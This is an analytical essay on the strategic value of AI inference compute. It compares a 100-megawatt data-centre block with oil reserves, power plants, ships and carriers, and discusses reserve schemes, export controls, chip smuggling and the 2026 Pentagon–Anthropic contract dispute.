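Dependence on a rival can build up in the same way. If 1,000 firms each save $100,000 a year by buying tokens from a rival state's cloud, no single purchase makes the country vulnerable, so no firm has a reason to pay more elsewhere. Together they save $100 million a year and give the rival a way to disrupt all of them at once.

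An investor couldn't count on making a profit by keeping spare chips to rent out at a very high price when other supplies failed. At a 2% yearly chance of a crisis, the average wait would be 50 years, and the block costs about $850 million a year to own and run. When the crisis came, the government might cap the rent or take over the machines.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues list several reasons supplies can fail, including sanctions, changes in company policy, physical attacks, cyberattacks, and exporters that raise prices or keep scarce capacity for themselves. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the United Arab Emirates. By one estimate they cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the $4.4 billion block would cost $220 million. This is a market price for the risk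 of war, but the policy would only repay the owner for lost machines, without supplying any computing to the people who had relied on them.

### The case for calling compute strategic

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the general argument that compute has strategic value because it is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and highly useful both economically and militarily. Most of its figures date from 2025 or earlier.

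The rise in rents during 2026 is better evidence of scarcity than the rise in chip prices that IAPS cites. After inflation, a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much as one did five years before, but it also did far more work, so computing itself became cheaper. The unsold servers of late November suggest, though, that the shortage might not last.

Better software also reduces how much compute a given task needs. The compute needed to train a model of fixed ability halves about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). After two years, a rival would need only an eighth as much. IAPS replies that labs use such savings to train larger models and serve more people. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, yet demand for chips kept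 growing.

A state can't rely on a lead in chips to keep a particular ability from a rival for long. But if both have the same efficient methods, a state with eight times its rival's compute can still do about eight times as much work.

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution goes further and argues that scarcity helps Chinese companies by forcing them to find efficient methods, which will be even more valuable once they have enough chips. IAPS answers that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips and companies would sell theirs. The tariff argument is weak, since governments often tax useful imports to protect local producers. Companies' behavior is more convincing evidence. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

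There is strong evidence that AI compute is concentrated in a few countries and companies. IAPS puts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Nvidia has 80–95% of the AI chip market, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Concentration can weaken a country as well as strengthen it. The United States, for example, has most of this capacity but depends on factories in Taiwan for the chips.

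Governments can control chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and the United States already limits their export. Controlling how people use them is much harder. Egan notes that smugglers have brought advanced chips into China, and that DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1's release, possibly by training on o1's output. Still, IAPS claims only that control is meaningful, not perfect, and that claim is sound.

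One objection to the premise about usefulness is that talent and data matter as much as compute. IAPS responds that compute is the main bottleneck and by far the largest expense of AI companies, with OpenAI spending nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. But the largest expense isn't necessarily the most important input. A restaurant, for example, spends more on rent than on water but can't open without either. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, written before the current boom, warned that a nation could acquire enough compute and still lack the skills to use it.

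Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a better reason to single out compute, which is that governments can do more about it. A country can build a data centre faster than it can train a generation of researchers, and it can track chips in a way it can't track data. This makes compute a good target for policy even if talent is just as important.

IAPS supports the military half of its premise mainly by comparing compute with oil and steel. Even if all four premises hold for compute as a whole, they don't make each block strategic. One more block adds little to the security of a country that already has thousands of megawatts, though it might add a great deal for a country that has none.

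### What more copies of a model can do

A developer can finish training before a crisis and store the weights on a disk. But as Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions*, a country can't stockpile tokens the way it can stockpile petroleum. The strategic use of inference capacity is therefore to run many copies of a model at short notice.

The block can generate an estimated 280 million tokens a second with short prompts, or 7 million with very long ones. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run 8 million copies with short prompts or 200,000 with very long ones. Agents usually have long prompts, so the lower number is the safer guide, though still a rough one. Running nonstop, 200,000 copies run for as many hours a year as about 880,000 full-time employees work.

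How useful that many copies are depends on the job. Suppose an intelligence agency collects 10 million documents a day and a copy needs two minutes to translate and summarise each one. About 14,000 copies, or 7% of the block, could keep up. More copies would help only if the agency collected more documents or wanted deeper analysis.

In cyber defence, a shortage of engineers can limit the value of extra compute. Suppose a government has a billion lines of software to check and each copy can check 5,000 lines an hour. All 200,000 copies would finish in an hour, and 2,000 copies would take about four days. Suppose they found 10,000 serious flaws, and 500 engineers could each repair and test two a day. The repairs would take ten days either way, so using a hundred times as many copies would save at most about four days out of fourteen. If AI could also write and test the repairs, the extra copies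 would be worth much more.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In an emergency, those organisations would probably all want extra compute capacity in the same week.

Military uses may need fewer copies but better protection. A few hundred copies helping to plan fuel deliveries would use a tiny part of the block, but they would have to keep running when the enemy attacked the network or the power supply.

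For research, the number of copies and the quality of the model can partly replace each other. If each copy has a chance *p* of solving a problem, and *N* copies try independently, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance for one copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 200,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
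| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model that is 100 times as likely to succeed needs only about a hundredth as many copies. If a model can't solve the problem at all, no number of copies will help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies helps less in practice than in the table.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery offers a test of whether quantity or quality matters more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newest US standards, which both companies plan to adopt by mid-2027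 instead of several years from now.

Knowledge of this kind has strategic value. A state that learned of the weaknesses first could protect its own systems or prepare to attack other people's, and its rivals couldn't buy the same knowledge on the market.

It is harder to tell how much of that value came from the quantity of compute. The companies haven't published their methods, the exact timing or how much compute they used. Both have unreleased models and very large numbers of chips, so either could explain why both succeeded.

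Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two other attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. Claude completed one of them in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Even if it had used all 48,000 chips in the block for that time, renting them would have cost only about $22 million at November's price. Many governments and companies could afford that, but few had a model capable of the work.

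The December discoveries may have taken far more compute, but access to the models probably mattered more than the number of chips running them. A country with the unreleased model and a few racks might have succeeded where one with 100 megawatts and only an older model found nothing. Creating those models required compute, but it was mostly training and research compute, which a buyer of inference capacity doesn't acquire.

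Expert knowledge mattered as well. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on a cryptography blog, explains that an attack is easy to check when anyone can run it in a few hours, but that subtler results often need human experts to check them, even when they come with a computer-checked proof.

The advantage may not last. In the joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Once rivals have comparable models, the number of copies each side can run will matter more.

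For now, developers decide who gets access. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The US government learned of the December weaknesses because two American companies reported them, and owning more chips would not have given the government that information.

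### The dispute over national inference capacity

Many governments want enough compute at home to run the AI their countries use. Leicht doubts this is worth the cost for most of them. A country that can serve all its own demand still has to import new chips and models, so it gains only a "marginal" amount of sovereignty. It also has to pay for expensive local data centres and may have to subsidise their customers.

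Leicht sees a case for running some services domestically, such as those that handle secret data, control a power grid or need very fast replies. Leicht mainly criticizes countries that buy chips without deciding what to use them for. In 2025, most of the national projects Leicht examined planned the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s. The 100-megawatt block, at about 121,000, would be near the bottom of that range.

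Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on where data centres are located. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own soil, and its armed forces are less exposed to a foreign provider cutting off access in a crisis. But they accept much of Leicht's premise, since foreign companies may still own the site, the chips still come from abroad, and a model that stops receiving updates falls behind. They propose a coalition of democracies that share the work of building and supplying data centres.

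Egan's CNAS report only partly supports building at home or with allies. It recommends keeping the most powerful compute in the United States and its closest allies, and letting less powerful systems go to other partners. It also recommends giving partners useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier compute. This serves American interests, but a partner might reasonably worry about dependence.

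Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues for treating compute infrastructure as a strategic asset comparable to energy reserves or military production. Rostoum compares deals over hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to agreements on military bases, because governments negotiate over where the chips go, who runs them and what the host owes in return. This is a good argument for securing supply, but it doesn't show that every country needs enough capacity for all its own inference.

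The disagreement is partly about how long a crisis would last. A country that buys tokens from abroad can lose service in a day, but one that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model can continue for years after a cut-off, though its model becomes steadily more outdated. Local capacity therefore helps a great deal in a six-month crisis and much less in a ten-year one.

It also depends on which uses the capacity protects. Suppose a country needs 500 megawatts of inference, of which 25 run hospitals, the power grid and defence. Building at home costs 20% more than the $8.5 million per megawatt a year that Epoch AI estimates, and the yearly chance of a six-month cut-off is 2%. The other figures are invented too:

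| | Critical uses | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 25 MW | 475 MW |
| Value of the work in the crisis | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Ordinary rent for six months | $0.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Strategic value per year | $192 million | $248 million |
| Extra cost of building at home per year | $43 million | $808 million |

In this example, the country should build the 25 megawatts at home and buy the rest wherever it is cheapest. Building the rest at home would be worth the extra cost only if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above about 6.5%. On these numbers, Leicht is right about general demand, but critical services justify domestic capacity, as its advocates argue.

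### Who controls a block

Owning a block doesn't give anyone full control over it, because several parties can interfere with its use:

| Party | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Choose tenants, set rents, switch machines off | Leases and local law |
| State where the chips stand | Tax, inspect, regulate or seize the site | Needs foreign chips and models |
| Chip supplier and its government | Refuse new chips and support | Installed chips can keep working |
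| Model developer | Set terms of use, withhold new models | May be unable to recall weights it has delivered |

These powers determine *k*, the chance that the block works for its user in a crisis. Suppose a country relies on a foreign owner, a foreign chip supplier and a foreign developer, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating. If their decisions are independent, *k* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Owning the chips raises it to 81%, and then also switching to an open-weight model raises it to 90%.

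If one foreign government can give orders to all three, removing one of them may achieve little. Even then, the country gains time by owning its chips and holding a copy of the weights, because a ban on new chips takes much longer to cause harm than the loss of a remote service.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much control a developer has over how its models are used. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the Department of War had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

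On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

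The two threats imply different views of Claude's strategic value. Compelling a company to supply a model makes sense if the government can't replace the model, while excluding the company is much easier when there are good alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Yet the government kept discussing uses for Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

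According to the court, Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. It relied on its contract to enforce the restrictions. Its other leverage was that the department could get a better Claude only if Anthropic trained and supplied one.

The Pentagon's supporters object to this kind of leverage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in a statement that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations." A military customer can reasonably refuse to grant such a veto, and the department was free to choose another vendor. The legal dispute was over the penalties the department imposed on Anthropic.

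The courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that Hegseth's designation broke the procurement law he had cited. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

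On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was not about chips. More compute would have let the Pentagon run more copies of Claude, but it would not have changed the contract or guaranteed access to the next model. To stop depending on Anthropic, the department would need another developer of similar quality, or model weights that it could legally use and improve without the original developer.

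## How compute compares with oil, power plants, ships and other strategic assets

Governments have long paid for assets they hope to need only in a crisis, such as stored oil, arms factories and warships. People who want AI compute treated the same way usually compare it with oil. The comparison chosen affects policy, because the best way to secure an asset depends on how long it can be stored, how fast it ages and who else can supply it.

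The table compares the 100-megawatt block with five older kinds of asset, using the same tests for each. The carrier is the US Navy's *Gerald R. Ford*. The costs of the carrier, the power plant and the factories are approximate, and the oil's value assumes a price of $80 a barrel.

| Test | The block | US oil reserve | Gas power plant, 100 MW | Steel or munitions plant | Aircraft carrier | Gold |
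|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4.4–5.2 billion | about $23 billion of oil | $0.1–0.3 billion | $0.5–4 billion | about $13 billion | market price |
| Service life | about 6 years for the chips | decades for the oil, 25 years for equipment | 30–40 years | decades | about 50 years | no limit |
| Storage | unused hours are lost | yes | fuel yes, power barely | products yes | unused sea time is lost | yes |
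| Resale | easy for chips in a shortage | easy | possible, as a business | slow | almost none | very easy |
| Substitutes | other data centres, older chips | few at short notice | other plants on the grid | imports, existing stocks | air bases, other ships | foreign currency |
| Dependence on a supplier | high for new chips and models | low once full | fuel and turbines | raw materials | one shipyard | none |
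| Exposure to attack | one fixed site, plus power and network | deep caverns, exposed pumps | one fixed site | one fixed site | mobile and defended, but a prime target | low if held at home |
| Use in a crisis | analysis, cyber defence, planning | replaces lost supply | keeps services running | makes weapons, after a delay | air power far from home | pays for imports |

Spread evenly over 50 years, the carrier's purchase price comes to about $260 million a year. The block's purchase price comes to about $570 million a year, if the chips have to be replaced every six years and the site lasts 20. The carrier costs far more to crew and operate.

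The block is also an easier target than underground oil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that interruptions inside them can now put vital national functions at risk. Because users reach a data centre over a network, work from a site that goes down can move to spare chips hundreds of miles away, which partly offsets this risk.

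### Oil keeps and GPU-hours don't

Congress authorised the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the oil embargoes of that decade. The oil sits in 60 caverns in salt domes under Texas and Louisiana, according to *Energy Security* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. To release it, operators pump water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil up into commercial pipelines. The government requires the reserve to start releasing oil within 13 days of an order and to sustain 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days.

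In early November 2026 the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve was down to 282.2 million barrels, the least since 1982, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration puts the reserve's authorised capacity at 714 million barrels, so it was about 40% full. If drawn down at the full design rate, the remaining oil would last about two months.

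The reserve can release oil about six times faster than it can take it in, so years of small purchases can become a very large supply at short notice. Unused compute can't be stored this way. If a government leaves the block of 48,000 chips idle for ten years, it will have only those chips' normal output on the first day of a crisis, and the chips will be obsolete.

This makes insurance against a cut-off much more expensive for compute. The International Energy Agency requires members that import oil to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and those stocks cost as much as 90 days of imported oil. A country that imports 500 megawatts of inference would need 500 megawatts of its own chips and buildings to replace that service for 90 days. These would cost about $22 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, while 90 days of the imported service is worth about $3.9 billion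 at November's index rent.

Idle chips also lose value in a way that oil doesn't. If rental prices fall 30% a year, a chip held in reserve for three years loses about two-thirds of its earning power. Oil prices move too, but a barrel stored in a cavern today will yield the same amount of fuel in 2032.

The oil reserve's pumps and pipes wear out. GAO found that a $1.4 billion refit, planned to keep the four sites running for another 25 years, was late and had shrunk so much that one site got nothing. In December 2025 the reserve could release oil at only about 61% of the intended rate, according to Quartz (2026). A compute reserve would have the same problem more often, since the block needs about $3.0 billion of new hardware roughly every six years.

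A government can store some of what compute produces. For example, it can use AI to find and repair flaws in its software before an attack, or to translate an archive before anyone needs it. The block is like a munitions plant, whose owner can't save up unused factory time but can fill a warehouse with shells. The government can't do work in advance if it depends on events in a crisis, such as analysing messages that an enemy hasn't sent yet.

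### What an embargo does

IAPS supports the oil analogy by citing the Second World War, when oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and, after the US embargo of 1941, over Japan. But chips are machines rather than fuel, so a ban on new chips leaves the installed ones running, whereas a country that loses its oil imports has to stop using vehicles once its stocks run out. Losing a remote AI service is more like an oil embargo, except that the user has no stock to draw down.

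The supply of chips is also more concentrated than the supply of oil. In the speculative essay *The Compute Bloc*, Gretzinger argues that geology spread oil among many countries, which eventually had to negotiate with one another, while a few companies control advanced chipmaking. Gretzinger considers this concentration more durable than any oilfield, because a new leading-edge chip factory takes many years and tens of billions of dollars to build.

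The claim about concentration is right, but the claim about durability is less certain. US petroleum imports peaked in 2005, and by 2020 the country was a net exporter, so a dependence that once seemed permanent ended in 15 years. A determined state might build its own chip industry in a similar time. CEPA reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best AI chips in 2026, after a US official estimated that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Those chips are still well behind Nvidia's for training frontier models.

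Gretzinger also describes compute as becoming a reserve asset, which a state holds because owning it brings power. Gold is the usual example, and the block is similarly easy to resell, at least during a shortage. But a central bank can store gold for decades, while a state that kept its savings in GB300s could lose most of their value much sooner.

### The closest match

A power plant is the best physical comparison to inference compute. It turns an input into something users need immediately, its unused output is lost, and its owner has to recover a large fixed cost from the hours it sells. Some electricity markets pay plants to be available, which is a sensible way to pay for any capacity needed only occasionally. The main difference is that a power plant lasts several times as long as a chip and produces the same electricity throughout.

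Merchant ships and airliners are a better guide to what a government should do. Their unused days can't be recovered either. Private owners keep them busy in peacetime, and in a crisis a government can call on them for something quite different from their usual trade. They can serve distant places, as a data centre can over a network but a power plant usually can't. A government that needs cargo ships for one war every few decades doesn't normally keep all the ships it would need at anchor, because others will pay to use them in the meantime.

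A warship is a poor comparison for most compute because compute can switch between customers and uses. The same block can serve office workers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon, as long as it meets the agency's security rules. An aircraft carrier has one job and one customer, and can't be rented to others in peacetime.

### Proposals for a compute reserve

In a May 2026 letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged congressional leaders to secure what the company called strategic compute, meaning a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff for running advanced AI (Lehane, 2026). Lehane cites the petroleum reserve as an instructive precedent but accepts that there are differences.

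The letter's best argument is that an agency that waits for a useful model before ordering chips will always be late, because new models arrive every few months and new data centres take much longer. Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI would benefit from more government machines that could run its models, but the argument holds whichever company's models they run. Lehane also asks for "refreshable" compute, which concedes the main weakness of the oil analogy, which is that chips become outdated and have to be replaced.

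Venado also shows that chips alone aren't enough, since Los Alamos needed the model too. The government's oil reserve has a similar limitation because it holds crude, which is of little use to drivers until commercial refineries turn it into fuel. A compute reserve needs either an open-weight model or a developer contract that will still apply in a crisis.

An older American proposal relies more on existing capacity. The *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, builds on a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers access to supercomputers in 2020. A pilot office now works on the idea with the Departments of Energy and Defense and two science agencies. According to NITRD, the aim is to have machines, experts and access rules ready in advance, using federal, academic and commercial computers. The office reported on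 a practice exercise in December 2024.

The consortium's use of machines that were already in service also had drawbacks. OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council’s Blueprint* reports that it significantly affected the researchers those machines normally served and the workloads of the staff involved.

Some other plans use "reserve" differently. CalCompute, a Californian proposal described in Lawfare, would give researchers and start-ups access to computing. It could be good science policy, but it wouldn't help in a crisis unless the state also had the right to take the machines back.

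### How the air fleet works

The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet offers a tested way to use private capacity. Airlines pledge particular aircraft by contract and keep flying them commercially. The military first asks for volunteers and activates the fleet only if it still has too few aircraft. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* describes three stages of activation, for a minor regional crisis, a major war and national mobilisation. Airlines must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours. They keep control of their aircraft and can refuse missions they consider too risky.

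In return, members get preference for the military's peacetime charter business, so the government pays for much of this reserve capacity by buying flights it needs anyway. It could pay for reserve compute the same way, through cloud contracts.

In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan, and commercial airliners flew more than 420 flights in support. Federal Times (2023) reports that this was only the third activation of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in more than 70 years.

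A cyberattack would make many companies want more compute at the same time as the government, which would raise the price. Aircraft are different because a war often reduces demand for holiday flights. The government could reduce the damage by calling on a lab's research chips first, because a lab can pause a training run without cutting off hospitals or banks. The lab would still want compensation for losing time against its competitors.

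### Idle chips or a right to call on them

The earlier example allows a rough comparison of the two methods. In that example, there is a 2% chance each year of a six-month crisis in which the block would prevent $20 billion of losses.

A state that leaves the block idle still pays nearly the full cost of owning it. Under Epoch AI's cost model, the full cost is $850 million a year, and idling the block lowers it to about $800 million by saving most of the electricity. Over the average 50-year wait for a crisis, that adds up to $40 billion.

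With a right to call on a private block, the state only has to cover what the owner expects to lose and the cost of staying ready:

yearly cost = *q* × *L* + *c*

Here *q* is the chance of the crisis, *L* is the owner's loss if the state takes the block, and *c* is the yearly cost of drills, security checks and spare equipment. Suppose rents triple in the crisis. The owner then gives up $4.8 billion of rent over six months and owes its usual customers another $1.0 billion for breaking their contracts. With *q* at 0.02 and *c* at $30 million, the owner's expected yearly cost is 0.02 × $5.8 billion + $30 million, or $146 million. The state might cover this with a standing fee of $114 million a year, plus the ordinary rent of $1.6 billion if it uses the block.

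A state-owned block is more likely to work when the state needs it, so the table uses a 95% chance for the state-owned block and 70% for the private one. All of these inputs are invented except the cost of ownership and the ordinary rent.

| Per year | State-owned, idle | Right to call on a private block |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $800 million | $146 million |
| Average losses prevented | $380 million | $280 million |
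| Net value | −$420 million | +$134 million |

On these figures, the idle block is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a crisis exceeds about 4.2%. The air fleet has been activated three times in just over 70 years, which is almost exactly that rate. But the 2021 activation needed only 18 aircraft, and few emergencies would cost $20 billion for lack of one data centre. The right to call is worth its cost if the yearly chance is about 0.4% or more.

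Its weak point is the assumption that the block could do the government's work at all. If the chance of that fell below about 37%, the right would cost more than it was worth. For classified work, the chance could be close to zero. US intelligence agencies run their most secret systems on machines that never connect to the public internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), companies can't quickly upgrade an ordinary data centre to that standard, so the owner would have to build it that way from the start.

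A state could also buy the block and rent it out until a crisis. Five-year leases in late 2026 paid $1.0 billion to $1.9 billion a year for a block of this size, which is more than the block costs to own. A clause that let the state take the chips back would lower the rent, but the reserve might still cost almost nothing. However, the state would then be an investor in data centres and would lose money if rents collapsed.

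The US Air Force is trying another arrangement, in which it supplies the land. It has opened more than 3,100 acres on five bases to private data centres, each of which must use at least 100 megawatts and be worth more than $500 million. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* reports that leases can run for up to 50 years and that the projects need not be related to defence. A data centre on a military base is easier to guard, but the government would still need a separate agreement to use the chips, and the best time to ask for one is before it signs the lease.

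### What export controls reveal

The inputs to such calculations are guesses, so it would help to infer strategic value from what governments give up. The clearest case is the US decision to let Nvidia sell some H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees that the Trump administration had first asked for 50%. Huang offered 15% and they settled on 25%, as BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports from transcripts published on 4 December.

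Assuming an H200 sells for $30,000, the government's share is $7,500 a chip. An official who weighed only that money against the danger from Chinese AI would agree to the sale if the expected harm from each chip was below $7,500. A block of computing power equals about 121,000 H200s, so the expected harm from a block would have to be below about $900 million.

That isn't a reliable ceiling on the harm. The administration may also have wanted to create jobs, advance trade talks or have Chinese companies depend on American chips, and any of these could have justified accepting greater harm. It also negotiated the 25% with Nvidia, so the figure depends partly on how much Nvidia wanted the sales.

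The US has licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to China, equal to almost five of the blocks in peak arithmetic speed, but most of the sales haven't happened. In July a US official called the shipments so far "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in one quarter. In November it stopped shipping them and left China out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or 14% of the licensed number.

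The remaining 500,000 chips represent about $15 billion of forgone sales. The controls cost Nvidia less than that, because in a shortage it can use much of the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for customers elsewhere. The US government loses even less, since it gives up only its share of the sales and some tax. Because the controls cost the government very little, they are weak evidence that it places a high value on the chips it withholds.

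China's own restrictions are more informative. In August, Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case and requiring companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips, up to about 100,000 per company, outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, connects this with China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips. Chinese companies wanted the H200s and could have used them immediately, but Beijing gave up some of that benefit to protect its own chip makers. It evidently places considerable value on not depending on an American supplier. Beijing gave up less than it seems, though, because Chinese companies could still use the chips they kept abroad.

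### What smuggled chips are worth

The US bans exports of the newer B300 chip to China, but dealers in Shenzhen offer it openly. In November 2026 they were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). For an eight-chip server, that is up to $425,000 a chip.

Ordinary commercial demand, rather than strategic value, can explain most of this price. Spread over four years of continuous use, $425,000 is about $12 an hour. American customers were paying around $9 an hour to rent a B300 on demand that month, and SpaceX had been charging $15.50 for its Blackwell chips. A Chinese company that couldn't rent such chips could pay the dealer's price and still have costs similar to those of some American labs.

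The $3.4 million price also can't be applied to all 48,000 chips to value the block at $20 billion in China, because it is the top asking price for a small number of servers. It includes the dealer's profit and compensation for the risk of seizure, and buyers probably get no support from Nvidia.

Changes in price are better evidence than the price level of whether controls restrict supply. In June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, also reports that buyers were converting gaming chips for AI. The crackdown evidently made good chips harder to get, but buyers had poor but usable substitutes.

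A US rule on remote access in November aimed to stop Chinese companies from using banned chips in other countries' data centres. Thousands of B300s then reportedly went up for resale, and one Shenzhen vendor spoke of selling to Russians and Iranians as well (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). If owners sold because they had lost Chinese tenants, the rule may have moved some chips from places where the US had some influence to places where it has none.

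### What public spending reveals

Governments also spend their own money on compute. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and facilities for US spy agencies, which Congress still had to approve. It also moved another $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner. At ordinary construction costs, $9 billion would pay for about two of the 100-megawatt blocks and $800 million for about 18 megawatts. The agencies would get less capacity than this because secure sites cost more.

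The agencies hadn't budgeted for sites that could power and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so they couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. One way around this was to let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which also runs on older chips, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The White House was willing to set aside that policy to keep a frontier model running on the chips the agency had. This is good evidence that it valued the agency's access more than the policy, but it doesn't show how much the access was worth in dollars.

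Other budgets are harder to interpret. The US Department of Energy has started a $5 billion phase of its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, but some of the value it expects is scientific. Europe has announced €30 billion of AI "gigafactories", most of which Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, describes as unfunded. An announcement without funding is very weak evidence of what a government would pay.

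Even real spending doesn't separate strategic value from ordinary value. If an agency buys a block for $5 billion and would have paid $4.4 billion for an ordinary one, only the extra $600 million reflects a desire for security or control. Governments rarely publish that difference. Officials can also overpay because a supplier lobbied well, or underpay because voters don't notice a missing data centre until something fails. Current budgets may be too low if a wartime shortage of compute would be "catastrophic", as a retired general quoted by Ma (2026) says in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*.

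### One block and a nation's whole capacity

A single block of compute can usefully be compared with a power plant, a merchant ship or an airliner. The comparisons concern how one asset earns money, ages and changes hands, which hardly depends on how many others a country has.

Oil is a better comparison for a nation's total compute than for a single block. One cavern would hold about 12 million barrels, worth about $1 billion at $80 a barrel, and emptying it would barely affect the world price. After war in the Middle East disrupted supplies in 2026, the International Energy Agency's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States. A release of that size can limit a price rise for everyone, because oil trades in a world market. Similarly, adding one block to the market for Blackwell chips would barely lower rents, while a country that controlled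 most of the world's chips could change both the price and who could buy them.

Steel is also useful for comparison with a country's total compute. Countries at war need enough steel for thousands of tanks and ships, and one mill more or less seldom decides the outcome. A single aircraft carrier, however, can give a navy air power in a region where it had none. The block of compute could matter that much to a small country with no other advanced chips, but not to the United States.

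A country with a large total supply of compute can still have local shortages. The United States has most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, yet its spy agencies ran short of suitable chips for their classified networks. To those agencies, one block built to the right standard would have been worth more than thousands of megawatts of commercial chips they couldn't use.
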